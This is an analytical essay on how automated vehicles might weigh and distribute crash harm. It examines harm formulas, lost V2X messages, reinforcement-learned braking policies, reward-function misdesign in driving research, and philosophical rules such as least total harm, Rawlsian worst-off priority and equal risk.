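The forward-looking rule that worked in the first example has car 2 brake at 5.52 m/s² here, which produces the worst result in the table. Car 3 hits car 2 and pushes it into car 1, the car it was braking to avoid. A better rule for car 2 has to account for the car behind it.

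Braking at 4.0 and at 6.6 m/s² gives the same total harm to two decimal places. In one case the people in car 1 are in a crash and those in car 3 are not, and in the other it is the reverse. An engineer trying to minimise total harm has no reason to prefer either. Looking at the worst-off car doesn't help, since the largest individual harm is also practically the same.

With equal masses, the lowest total is 4.64 m/s for the gentle option, at about 4.05 m/s², and 4.56 m/s for the hard option, at about 6.5 m/s². A computer that strictly minimised the total would therefore brake hard and involve car 3 to reduce the total by 0.08 m/s (0.3 km/h). It would be hard to justify that choice to the people in car 3 on the basis of such a small difference.

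Unequal weights break the tie. Suppose each car is weighted by the number of people in it, and car 3 carries four people while the others carry one each. The weighted harm is still 4.69 if car 2 brakes gently, but 11.7 if it brakes hard, so car 2 brakes gently and hits car 1. Weights could also reflect fault, for instance if car 3 was following too closely, but whether they should is a moral question.

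The results are also less robust than their two decimal places suggest. At 4.0 m/s², car 3 misses car 2 by 17 centimetres, and at 6.6 m/s², car 2 stops 28 centimetres short of car 1. A small error in a measured distance or in tyre grip could turn one crash into two. The total also depends on the order of the crashes. At 5.01 m/s², the first crash changes from car 2 hitting car 1 to car 3 hitting car 2, and with equal masses the total drops abruptly from about 7.0 to 5.7.

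Even the tie depends on the rule that each pair collides only once. Without that rule, car 2, braking at 4.0 m/s², would hit car 1 again at 1.4 m/s, and car 3 would then hit car 2 at just under 1 m/s. These light contacts would make gentle braking worse than hard braking. Any model that adds harms together can still produce equal totals when the victims differ, but the ranking of 4.0 and 6.6 m/s² is not reliable enough to base a decision on.

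### What the harm number measures

For a single crash with equal weights, the masses cancel out of the total:

H1 + H2 = (m2 + m1) / (m1 + m2) × Δv = Δv

In a single crash, the total harm equals the closing speed, and mass affects only how that harm is divided. If a 20-tonne lorry or a one-tonne car hits another one-tonne car at 5 m/s, the total harm is 5. The car that is hit bears 4.76 of that if the lorry hits it and 2.5 if the other car does. Mass can also affect the total if another crash follows, because it changes the speeds after the first.

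Low-speed crash tests support how the formula divides harm between light and heavy cars. In *A multimodal approach for assessing the risk of cervical spine injury*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a small car of 1,110 kg and an SUV of 1,975 kg into each other at 8 to 10 km/h. When the SUV hit the small car squarely from behind at 8.6 km/h, the small car's speed changed by about 7.4 km/h. When the small car hit the SUV at 8.9 km/h, the SUV's speed changed by only about 3.6 km/h. The comparison is rough because the second impact was off-centre and at an angle, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts and about the right size.

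It is less certain whether harm should grow in proportion to closing speed. Sidorenko and colleagues mention that squaring the closing speed would make the formula reflect the energy of the crash, and Wang and colleagues adopted the squared version. *Longitudinal Safety Analysis For Heterogeneous Platoon Of Automated And Human Vehicles* (2018) had already described a central controller that brakes a line of cars to minimise a measure of their relative kinetic energy. The masses also cancel in the squared version, leaving a total of Δv² for one crash.

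Squaring the speeds reverses the ranking of one crash at 5 m/s and two crashes at 3 m/s each. The single crash counts as less harm under the linear formula (5 against 6), but the two slower crashes count as less harm under the squared formula (18 against 25).

Injury research does not clearly favour either. Limousis-Gayda and Hashish (2020), in *A Proposed Algorithm to Assess Concussion Potential in Rear-End Motor Vehicle Collisions*, pooled earlier studies and found that head acceleration rises with the car's speed change to the power of 1.32, which is between linear and squared. If harm followed the same curve, the single crash would score 8.4 and the two milder crashes 8.6. The ranking reverses at a power of 1.36, and the pooled data are too scattered to distinguish that from 1.32, since the curve explains only 59 percent of the variation. Head acceleration is also a cause of injury, not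 a measure of it.

Serious injuries may also occur only above a certain change in speed. *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* reports no moderate or severe brain injuries in its reconstructed crashes among car occupants whose vehicle changed speed by less than 19 km/h.

The same study observed no serious brain injuries among pedestrians and cyclists below 8 km/h. With equal masses and a restitution of 0.3, a closing speed of 5 m/s changes each car's speed by about 12 km/h. If harm means serious brain injury, both the single crash and the two milder ones would count as harmless. Geisslinger and colleagues' S-shaped curve reflects this better than either formula because it stays low at low speeds and then rises steeply. Sidorenko and colleagues used only the mass-and-speed term from inside that curve.

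In the tied example, each car in the crash changes speed by about 11 km/h. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, where the change was at most 7.5 km/h, seven of the 12 volunteers had pain immediately afterwards and three still had it a week later. Scans showed no damage to anyone's neck. The volunteers were healthy adults who knew the impact was coming, so people in real crashes may be hurt more badly. Even so, the choice between 4.0 and 6.6 m/s² mostly affects who gets a sore neck, and presenting it as a decision about who dies would be misleading.

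The formula also assigns equal harm to the car in front and the car behind if their masses are equal, but in real rear-end crashes the driver in front is injured more often. Chen, Song and Ma (2019), in *Investigation on the Injury Severity of Drivers in Rear-End Collisions Between Cars*, analysed 15,159 such crashes in the United States and found that 33.4 percent of the drivers in front were injured, compared with 19.4 percent of those behind. In the tied example, car 2 hits car 1 if it brakes gently and is hit from behind if it brakes hard. Its driver would probably be safer if it braked gently, although the formula gives car 2 the same harm either way. The total harm would not change, since each option puts one driver in front and one behind, but a manufacturer that wanted to protect its own customer would have a reason to choose gentle braking.

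### When messages get lost

Car 2 can measure some of what it needs with its own sensors, such as the distance and speed of its neighbours, but not their masses, how hard they can brake, or when car 3 will start braking. Sidorenko and colleagues propose that cars include these facts in the messages they already exchange, along with each car's weight W. They do not discuss who would set or check that weight.

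All three cars need radios that can exchange warnings, and few cars have them. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, describe the deployment of these radios as only beginning, while more than 30 percent of the world's vehicles have driver-assistance sensors. They note that the chance that two cars can exchange a warning rises with the square of the share of cars equipped. For three cars, it rises with the cube. If half of all cars had radios, a random group of three would have a one-in-eight chance of being able to carry out the plan. At 20 percent, the chance would be less than one in a hundred.

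Simple warnings are useful well before that point, and they don't require a car to choose who should be hit. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues simulated emergency braking by human drivers on a motorway at 130 km/h. Sensors detect only the car directly ahead, so in a long line the drivers' delays add up, whereas a radio warning can come from several cars ahead. Collisions fell by half when 45 percent of vehicles had both sensors and radios. With radios alone it took about 55 percent, and with sensors alone about 66 percent.

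*Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2024) extends the model to cover messages that fail to arrive. Car 1 repeats its warning at a fixed interval, and each message has probability p of getting lost. The chance that the nth message is the first to arrive is p^(n−1) × (1 − p). If p is 10 percent, the first message arrives 90 percent of the time, and the second is the first to arrive 9 percent of the time. Each combination of arrival times for cars 2 and 3 has its own probability and total harm, which together give the risk.

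Sidorenko and colleagues use the risk to compare two ways of braking. In "normal" braking, cars 2 and 3 both brake as hard as they can as soon as a warning arrives. In "ethical" braking, each waits until a time agreed in advance, and car 2 then brakes at a rate chosen to reduce harm. Waiting gives both cars time to receive the warning. The 2023 paper estimated that delays of about 140 milliseconds for car 2 and 160 for car 3 would keep the chance of failure to 1 percent if messages are sent every 100 milliseconds. Sidorenko and colleagues require that ethical braking never have a higher risk than normal braking.

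They give three examples, all with equal weights:

- In the first, normal braking avoids a crash more than 80 percent of the time. With coordination, any deceleration between 3.9 and 6.8 m/s² raises this to as much as 100 percent.
- In the second, the cars plan to brake as soon as the first message is due. Normal braking avoids a crash only about 15 percent of the time. The best coordinated plan raises this to 94 percent and cuts the risk from 2.66 to 0.18.
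- In the third, coordination lowers the risk but makes a crash certain, whereas normal braking has a 1.8 percent chance of avoiding one.

In the third example, two reasonable standards conflict. Normal braking gives the best chance of avoiding a crash, but coordinated braking gives the lowest expected harm. Sidorenko and colleagues think it unreasonable to reject coordination for a 1.8 percent chance of no crash. They suggest accepting any total harm up to 2, in which case coordinated braking succeeds 88.7 percent of the time and normal braking still only 1.8 percent. Their argument is sensible, but the limit of 2 is another value judgement, and the people in the crash might want it justified.

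Coordination can also cause a crash if only one of the cars detects that the plan has failed. In the first example from the 2023 paper, every crash is avoidable. But suppose car 1 sends a warning every 0.1 seconds and car 2 misses the first five. Car 3 receives the first warning and waits, as agreed, until 0.8 seconds. Car 2 receives the sixth at 0.6 seconds, too late to start braking at 0.5 as planned, so under the 2024 rules it brakes at its maximum of 7 m/s². Car 3 is still waiting and hits car 2 at about 5.3 m/s. If car 3 had braked as soon as it received the warning, it would have stopped more than 8 metres short.

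If each message independently has a 10 percent chance of being lost, five in a row will be lost once in 100,000 times. The 2024 paper assumes this independence. But losses may come in runs, and *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) models both random and consecutive losses. It warns that a collision may happen if a braking car cannot communicate its intended deceleration in time. If a single cause made several messages fail in a row, the dangerous case would be far more common than once in 100,000.

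Engineers have long known about this kind of disagreement between cars. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures* (2014) gives an example in which the middle car of three stops receiving messages from the car behind and cannot tell whether that car is still cooperating. The paper proposes that all three switch to the most cautious mode and widen the gaps between them. That works in ordinary driving, but an emergency leaves no time for it. In *Unreliable V2X communication in cooperative driving*, Thunberg, Bischoff and colleagues (2021) calculate how long a car has to react when another brakes unexpectedly, so that cars can choose safe gaps in advance. *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (2023) proves that its protocol for changing braking limits stays safe even if messages arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all.

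A similar principle would fix the failed plan above. Car 3 could treat 0.8 seconds as the latest time to start braking, and start earlier if the warning arrives earlier. In that example, the only effect would be to give car 2 more room. But if a fourth car were close behind, car 3 would face the same choice that car 2 faces now.

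## What simulations of learned braking policies have shown

In the three-car calculations, car 2 brakes at a constant deceleration until it stops. A real car can brake gently at first, giving the car behind time to react, and then brake harder. The best braking sequence is difficult to find with formulas because the cars' speeds change abruptly at every collision, so Wang and colleagues trained a network to find it by trial and error in a simulator.

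### The reward and the two training algorithms

At each time step, the network's score is:

r_total = w_h × r_collision + w_p × r_risk + w_j × r_jerk + r_terminal

The terms r_collision, r_risk and r_jerk penalize collisions, getting too close too fast and abrupt changes in braking, and r_terminal rewards finishing without a crash. r_collision is minus the squared closing speed, multiplied by a coefficient k that can differ between collisions with car 1 and car 3.

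If both values of k are 1, the masses cancel and the first term is exactly minus the total harm. If they differ, they act much like harm weights, making one collision count for more than the other. The paper gives no values for k or for the three w's, though it states that they will be published on GitHub. A reader therefore cannot tell from the paper alone whether the network is penalized as much for hitting the car in front as for being hit from behind.

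Wang and colleagues trained networks with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO improves a policy in small steps and discourages any update that would change the probability of an action by more than 15 percent. SAC learns from a store of up to a million past steps and gives the network extra reward for varying its actions, to keep it exploring. When radio delays were short, SAC learned faster and PPO more steadily. When delays were long, both reached nearly the same low score, because car 2 had too little time to do anything useful.

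The finished system, called a hybrid, adds the fallback, in which car 2 switches to the best constant deceleration if it predicts that the network would cause more harm.

### Results in 10,000 simulated emergencies

The main test used 10,000 randomly generated emergencies, with gaps of 5 to 10 metres and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s (65 to 79 km/h), so the vehicles were roughly a quarter to half a second apart. They weighed between 4.5 and 5.9 tonnes, more like delivery lorries than cars. The last column below is separately calculated by dividing the average harm by the share of emergencies with a collision. Harm is in m²/s² because this version of the formula squares the closing speed.

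| Method for car 2 | Emergencies with a collision | Average harm | Average harm when there is a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.59 | 35.8 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.88 | 11.6 |
| SAC with fallback | 59.0% | 5.70 | 9.7 |
| PPO with fallback | 59.7% | 5.62 | 9.4 |

Both learned versions cut average harm by 83 percent compared with full braking. Most of that reduction doesn't require a neural network, since braking at the best constant deceleration cuts harm by 71 percent. Compared with that constant deceleration, the learned versions reduce harm by about 43 percent, mainly by avoiding more collisions. The remaining collisions are only somewhat milder.

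The hybrid falls back on constant deceleration whenever that has the lower predicted harm, so it cannot do worse than constant deceleration as long as its predictions are right, however bad the network is. A smaller set of tests without the fallback gives better evidence for the learning. In those tests, both networks had lower average harm than constant deceleration at every total gap tested. The differences between SAC and PPO in the table are too small to favour either.

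The reported collision rates of 59 and 60 percent are lower than the simulation's described setup allows. Cars 1 and 3 always brake as hard as they can, so car 2 has no influence on where they stop unless there is a collision. A collision is certain if car 3 needs more road to stop than there is behind car 1's stopping point, or if car 2 is too close or too fast to stop behind car 1 even at full braking. At least one of these conditions holds in nearly 65 percent of the random emergencies, according to a separate calculation from the settings in the paper. The simulator must therefore differ from its description somewhere, perhaps in the delays or in how it advances time. The ranking of the four methods may well survive a correction, but the rates are not reliable as predictions.

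### Fewer collisions but more harm

Wang and colleagues also tested a PPO network whose training they had stopped too early, to show what the fallback is for. In 5,000 emergencies, the network collided 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for constant deceleration. But its average harm was higher, at 12.23 compared with 9.85, because its collisions were more harmful. Average harm per emergency with a collision was 16.4 for the network and 11.6 for constant deceleration.

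The unfinished network was safer than the formula when judged by the number of collisions, but not when judged by total harm. A developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore call either method better.

The reward function may partly explain the pattern, because the bonus for avoiding a collision encourages the network to risk a more harmful collision for a chance of avoiding one altogether. If the bonus is 20 points and each unit of harm subtracts one point, a manoeuvre that certainly causes a harm of 4 scores −4. A manoeuvre with an even chance of no collision or a harm of 16 scores +2 on average, so the reward favours it even though its expected harm is twice as high. The paper does not report the actual bonus, so this example shows only how such a reward can diverge from the total harm it is supposed to represent.

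With the fallback, the same unfinished network had a collision in 59.9 percent of emergencies and an average harm of 7.36, better than either method alone. The counts suggest that this is because the two methods succeed in different emergencies. Constant deceleration avoided a collision in 737 emergencies, the network in 1,263 and the hybrid in 2,005. (The hybrid's count is five more than the sum of the other two, so the runs cannot have been quite identical.) If the hybrid simply uses one method or the other in each emergency, the emergencies that the two methods handled can hardly overlap. The network must then have crashed in almost every emergency that constant deceleration would have handled, which could not be seen from its lower collision rate.

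### The same reward, but room for different cars

In one scenario, car 1 was travelling at 22 m/s, car 2 at 18 m/s and car 3 at 20 m/s, with a gap of 5 metres in front of car 2 and 9 metres behind it. The PPO network first accelerated and then braked as hard as it could, which left more room for car 3. The SAC network slowed down through most of the emergency, which left more room behind car 1. Both networks had learned from the same reward function with the same settings.

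A collision was avoidable in this scenario. With the delays and braking limits of the main test, a constant deceleration of 4.8 m/s² would stop all three cars and keep them more than 2 metres apart throughout. The networks differed in which side received more of the safety margin. If something goes wrong, such as the road being more slippery than expected, the people on the side with less room are more likely to be in the crash. No engineer chose that side, and an outsider could not have identified it by reading the reward function.

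The PPO network's manoeuvre also depends on the simulated car 2 being able to accelerate at up to 7 m/s², which would take it from standstill to 100 km/h in four seconds. A 5.5-tonne vehicle already travelling at 65 km/h could not accelerate that fast. Even if it could, its passengers might object to speeding up towards a braking car, and a driver who did so would have to justify it after a crash.

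### Why full braking is called "non-ethical"

Wang and colleagues offer no argument for this label. Full braking causes the highest total harm in their tests, so it does worst by their own standard. But the label suggests a moral failing, and it is hard to see one here. A driver who brakes fully when the car ahead stops suddenly has done what most people would expect. If car 2 has no radio and no information about car 3, full braking may be the most responsible choice.

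The test also puts full braking at a disadvantage, because car 2 can brake at 7 m/s² and car 3 only at 6. Wang and colleagues point out the strange result that, with full braking, larger gaps led to more harm on average, since car 2 had longer to slow down relative to a follower with weaker brakes. If all three cars start at 20 m/s with 7.5-metre gaps, the model gives a total harm of about 19 for full braking, compared with about 11 if car 2's brakes were only as strong as its neighbours'.

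"Uncoordinated" would have been a fair name for the benchmark, because it describes car 2's lack of coordination without implying that reducing the total is always the ethical choice.

### A policy trained to limit risk to everyone

In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a policy on simulated city streets that they rebuilt from recorded traffic, with cyclists and pedestrians as well as cars. The policy chooses a target speed and a position across the road, and conventional control software does the steering and braking.

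They keep ordinary driving goals and ethics apart. The reward covers speed, progress and smoothness, with 25 points for arriving, minus 10 for hitting a vehicle and minus 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A second formula measures ethical cost:

cost = 3.33 × average risk + 3.33 × average difference in risk + 3.33 × (worst harm)^γ

The first term is the mean risk across all road users. The second compares every pair of road users and grows when one bears much more risk than the other. The third depends on the most severe possible harm, however unlikely, and γ, a number of at least 1, controls how strongly extreme harms count. Harm is calculated from the same kind of S-shaped curve that Geisslinger and colleagues used. During training, the algorithm tries to keep this cost below a chosen limit while it maximises the reward. This limit applies to the average cost, so it is weaker than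 a limit on every manoeuvre.

The cost is close to zero most of the time, with rare spikes, so a network trained in the usual way hardly ever sees the cases that matter. Li and Okhrin therefore replay the surprising moments more often. They tested the result on 75 recorded traffic situations that the network had not seen in training, and compared it with a "selfish" version whose cost formula counts only the risk to the car itself. These are the averages under the strictest cost limit:

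| Policy | Risk to the car itself | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost in training | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Full method, own risk only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Full method, everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Simpler method, own risk only | 0.044 | 0.158 |
| Simpler method, everyone's risk | 0.046 | 0.213 |

With the full method, counting everyone's risk was better for everyone, including the car itself. A car that keeps its distance also protects its own passengers, so protecting them and protecting others may conflict less in ordinary traffic than crash dilemmas suggest. However, the results vary widely between situations, and under the loosest limit the car faced less risk with the version that counted only the car's own risk.

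The last two rows are more troubling. With the simpler training method, the policy meant to protect everyone put others at more risk than the selfish policy did under all three cost limits, even though it used the same ethical formula as in the full method. A developer therefore can't show that a car follows a good formula just by publishing the formula.

In one recorded situation, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The policy trained without the risk cost squeezes past, while the full method stays behind. In another, a car turns out of a side road even though the automated car has right of way. The policy without the risk cost collides with it, while the full method lets it in. Li and Okhrin report that, over two sets of test environments, their policy had 25 to 45 percent fewer conflicts than other policies with the same task success, and that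 comfort measures differed by no more than 5 percent.

The column for other people combines drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, so a low figure does not mean that each group is safer. Li and Okhrin give all road users equal weight in the cost formula and say a developer could protect pedestrians and cyclists more by raising their weights.

### How far a car must drive to make up for a crash

Most driving policies have to trade safety against getting somewhere, and a reward function fixes the rate of exchange whether or not its designer has thought about it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found a way to work out that rate. They compare the scores of three drives:

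- parked: the car never leaves its parking place;
- success: the car reaches its destination;
- crash: the car drives well until it crashes halfway.

Almost everyone would rank success first, parked second and crash last. If the reward function agrees, there is some probability of success, p, at which setting off scores exactly as well as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

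G is the total reward for a drive. For each crash at this break-even point there are p / (1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. The distance driven per collision is therefore:

distance per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

A policy scores better than one that refuses to drive only if its average distance between crashes exceeds a break-even distance. The longer this break-even distance, the more heavily the reward function penalizes a crash.

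One of their examples is a 2018 reward function for crossing a junction. It subtracts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. The calculation has four steps:

1. A parked car waits until the 20-second time limit, which is 100 time steps, and scores −1.
2. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps. It scores −0.2 + 1 = 0.8.
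3. A crash halfway across scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
4. Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. At roughly 20 metres per crossing, that is 0.11 km per collision.

This reward function scores a car that crashes once every 120 metres higher than one that stays still. The figure applies only to junctions, where crashes are more likely than on an open road, but five safe crossings per crash is an absurd standard even there.

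Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 in detail. For nine of these, they could calculate how the reward function scored a crash against staying parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher, so they have no break-even distance, meaning no distance per collision at which driving and staying parked score equally. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where the comparison is unfair.) The strictest of the nine broke even at 1.02 km per collision. It would still score driving above staying parked for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

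An extreme case comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward function gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for the maximum collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The penalty for leaving the lane is larger, but a crash halfway through a one-kilometre drive still scores 501, compared with 0 for staying parked.

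One reason for low crash penalties is that an untrained network crashes constantly, and a high penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its proper level as the driving improves. Either way, the final policy would be trained on a defensible reward function.

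Another of their eight checks is for reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that seems helpful, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of the outcome people want. They were confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this. It can backfire, since a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. They also asked researchers how they had chosen the numbers in their rewards. All eight teams that answered had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove in a way they liked. The teams had never intended the numbers as a judgement about how bad a crash is, even though the network is trained as if they were.

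### Reward functions since 2021

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers pay too little attention to reward design, and noted that conflicts between goals such as safety and progress remain hard to resolve. Reward shaping is still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists rewards for keeping a time gap, penalties for jerky steering and small bonuses for each moment without a collision.

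The break-even calculation gives similar results for some newer reward functions. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses one that subtracts 50 points for a collision and adds 100 for arriving. Ignoring its smaller terms, it breaks even at one successful trip for every two crashes, or one collision per trip length driven. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, after which the drive continues. An agent that hits one car and still arrives therefore scores 0.25, which is better than not setting off. These agents drive only in simulation, so nobody is at risk, but the same reward values would be indefensible in a real car.

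Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, use a collision penalty that grows with speed. The penalty is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, it is at most 2 points. Each waypoint along the route earns 0.25, so even at the most cautious setting, such a crash only cancels the reward for eight waypoints.

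Other work takes the opposite approach and treats any collision as a failure. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores a 3.2-second stretch of driving at −5 if it contains a collision, whatever else happens. Progress cannot make up for a crash, which brings the rule closer to a constraint, but a scrape and a fatal impact get the same score. Once a collision is certain, the score does not reward braking to make it less severe, so it could not be used to train the kind of policy that Wang and colleagues want.

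Wang and colleagues' own reward function has no term for progress, so the distance calculation does not apply to it, but several of the other checks do. They acknowledge that the r_risk term is shaping, and they judge the trained networks by harm instead of by the shaped score, as Knox and colleagues recommend. However, the missing weights leave the description of the reward function incomplete, and the formula for r_risk appears to contain a mistake. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap (less a safety margin) divided by the closing speed. When two cars are moving apart, the closing speed and the time to collision are both negative, and the formula as printed gives a bigger penalty than it does for cars about to hit each other. The code presumably handles this case separately, but a reader cannot confirm it from the paper.

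Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Using money would replace arbitrary points with a number that people can look up and dispute. Another option is to learn the reward from human ratings, as in *The Ethical Decision Head*. Knox and colleagues warn that there is no obvious way to tell whether a learned reward is right without already knowing the right reward, so it needs the same checks as a hand-written one.

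### What the simulated road leaves out

In Wang and colleagues' main test, car 2 knows the exact position, speed and braking ability of its neighbours, and car 3 always starts braking 0.8 seconds after car 1. The fallback predicts harm with the same kind of equations that the simulator uses to produce it. The test can therefore reveal a bad network but not inaccurate predictions. On a real road, the promise that the hybrid will never do worse than constant braking depends on those predictions being accurate.

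In the scenario with gaps of 5 and 9 metres, braking at a constant 4.8 m/s² keeps all three cars apart. But if a human is driving car 3 and takes 1.5 seconds to react, which is about average, car 3 hits car 2 at 22 km/h. The resulting harm is about 38, more than the average for full braking in the main test. Developers can look for such failures by varying reaction times, tyre grip and sensor errors in the simulator, though they will find only the kinds of failure they thought to include. Simulation is far safer than road testing, and developers can use it to repeat the same emergency with different policies, which they can't do on the road.

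Within its assumptions, a simulation can show whether a policy meets a stated standard. It can also show who bears the harm if the developer records harm for each vehicle, but Wang and colleagues report only the total. A simulation cannot establish which standard to use. If they doubled the penalty for being hit from behind and retrained the network, the new policy would probably result in less harm to car 3 and more to car 1, and score equally well by its own measure. Simulating another 10,000 emergencies would not show which of the two policies should be put in a car.

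## Arguments for how harm and risk should be weighted

Choosing between a policy that spares the car ahead and one that spares the car behind requires a moral argument. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several rules for distributing harm, most of which can be written as short formulas. In these formulas, R_i is the risk that a manoeuvre creates for person i, and n is the number of people it affects.

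### Least total harm

The simplest rule picks the manoeuvre with the smallest sum:

minimise R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n

One objection to minimising total harm is that the person who gets hurt to lower the total gains nothing from it. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin answer that people should judge the rule before anyone knows who will be in a crash. If everyone is equally likely to end up as the passenger, the pedestrian or the driver behind, each person's risk is the total divided by the number of people. The rule that minimises the total therefore also minimises each person's risk, so even a selfish person would vote for it.

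Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use a similar argument to defend a compulsory setting. If owners could choose how their cars behave, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would choose a setting that protects the owner, and everybody would then be at greater risk than if all the cars minimised total harm.

Both arguments depend on people facing similar risks. Suppose there are as many people in cars as on foot. Policy X gives each person in a car a risk of 2 and each pedestrian a risk of 6, while policy Y gives them 5 and 4. X has the lower total risk. Someone who spends half their time on the road in each role has a risk of 4 under X and 4.5 under Y, so they should choose X. But someone who walks 90 percent of the time has a risk of 5.6 under X and 4.1 under Y. Anyone who walks more than 60 percent of the time does better under Y, so the policy with the lower total would not win a unanimous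 vote.

A defender of policy X can reply that even frequent walkers will gain from automation. *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (Berkey, 2020) cites wide agreement that automated cars should greatly reduce deaths and injuries. Policy X may therefore be better for walkers than human driving, but that gives them no reason to accept X when Y is also available.

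The argument is stronger for three cars in a line, because most drivers are in each position at some time. But the owner of a small car bears more of the harm in every position.

### Priority to the worst-off

In *Ethics for Robots*, the philosopher Derek Leben defends a rule, which he derives from Rawls, of choosing the action that does best for whoever it leaves worst off. In terms of risk, that means minimising the largest R_i. Leben's version compares each person's probability of survival.

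Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on Danaher's blog, works through an example. Four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits them, and each has a 5 percent chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1 percent chance. Anyone the crash spares has a 99 percent chance. The algorithm then takes three steps:

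1. For each manoeuvre, find the lowest chance of survival. It is 5 percent for braking and 1 percent for swerving.
2. Choose the manoeuvre for which this number is highest. Here the car brakes.
3. If there is a tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next lowest. If the manoeuvres still tie at the end, choose at random.

Braking causes 3.8 deaths on average and swerving about 1. The choice also depends on small differences in the chances of survival. If these were swapped, so that the pedestrians had a 1 percent chance and the passenger a 5 percent chance, the car would swerve, although the average number of deaths from each option would hardly change.

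The argument for the rule is that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who do not know who they will be, would want the worst position to be as good as possible. They would reject a rule that could leave them with almost no chance so that others could be a little safer.

Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects Leben's answer by appealing to a standard condition on rational choice called the Archimedean property. Under this condition, someone who prefers a good outcome to a poor one, and a poor one to a terrible one, would risk the terrible outcome to get the good one instead of the poor one, if the risk were small enough. The worst-off rule always forbids that gamble. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a single person a 1 percent chance of survival and a million others 99 percent, while another gives everybody 2 percent. The rule requires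 the second, though hardly anyone behind the veil would choose it. Keeling also doubts that the rule follows from Rawls, whose theory distributes primary goods, meaning things that people want whatever their other aims, because a probability of survival may not be a primary good even though survival is.

Danaher reports two replies from Leben to the charge that his rule is counterintuitive. People who took the veil seriously might favour the rule after all, and any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second reply is fair, but the first is hard to reconcile with Leben's own example, in which someone equally likely to be any of the five people has a 24 percent chance of surviving if the car brakes and a 79 percent chance if it swerves. The veil supports the worst-off rule only if the people behind it ignore the odds. The economist John Harsanyi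 used an equal-chance veil to argue for the highest average welfare, which for a fixed group of people comes close to the least total harm.

The rule might also reward carelessness, since it gives priority to the person most likely to die. Leben thinks the effect would be small, because such dilemmas are rare and precautions still protect people in every other kind of crash.

A milder rule would give the worst-off person's risk extra weight without letting it override everything else. That avoids Keeling's objection, but somebody then has to choose the weight.

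### Equal risk

Least total harm can put nearly all the risk on one person. A rule of equal risk counters this by minimising the average difference between people's risks:

minimise the average of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of people

The rule can reduce a difference in risk by making the better-off person worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. For example, risks of 4 and 4 are more equal than risks of 1 and 3, but worse for both people.

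De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, produced a striking failure of an equality rule in a simulator. Two pedestrians step in front of an automated car, an oncoming car blocks the other lane, and a crash is unavoidable. These are the expected harms for two of the available manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Automated car | First pedestrian | Oncoming car | Second pedestrian | Rule's score (lower is better) |
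|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer without braking | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0.735 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Steer and accelerate | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 46.05 |

The car accelerates, although accelerating is worse for all four parties. The scores match a formula that multiplies each party's harm by the square of its distance from the average and sums the results. Hitting the second pedestrian raises the average harm from 1.45 to 2.69, so the harm to the first pedestrian is closer to the average and the score improves.

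De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this rule had worse consequences than the two others they tried, and suggest a different measure might help. The average difference between pairs would have helped here, since it is 2.40 for the first manoeuvre and 2.87 for the second. But that measure can level down too, as the example of 4 and 4 shows. A safer design would first discard any manoeuvre that is worse for everyone than some alternative, and only then consider equality. Their version of Rawls's rule is similar in that it starts from the most equal option and departs from it only to help the worst-off person without increasing anyone else's harm.

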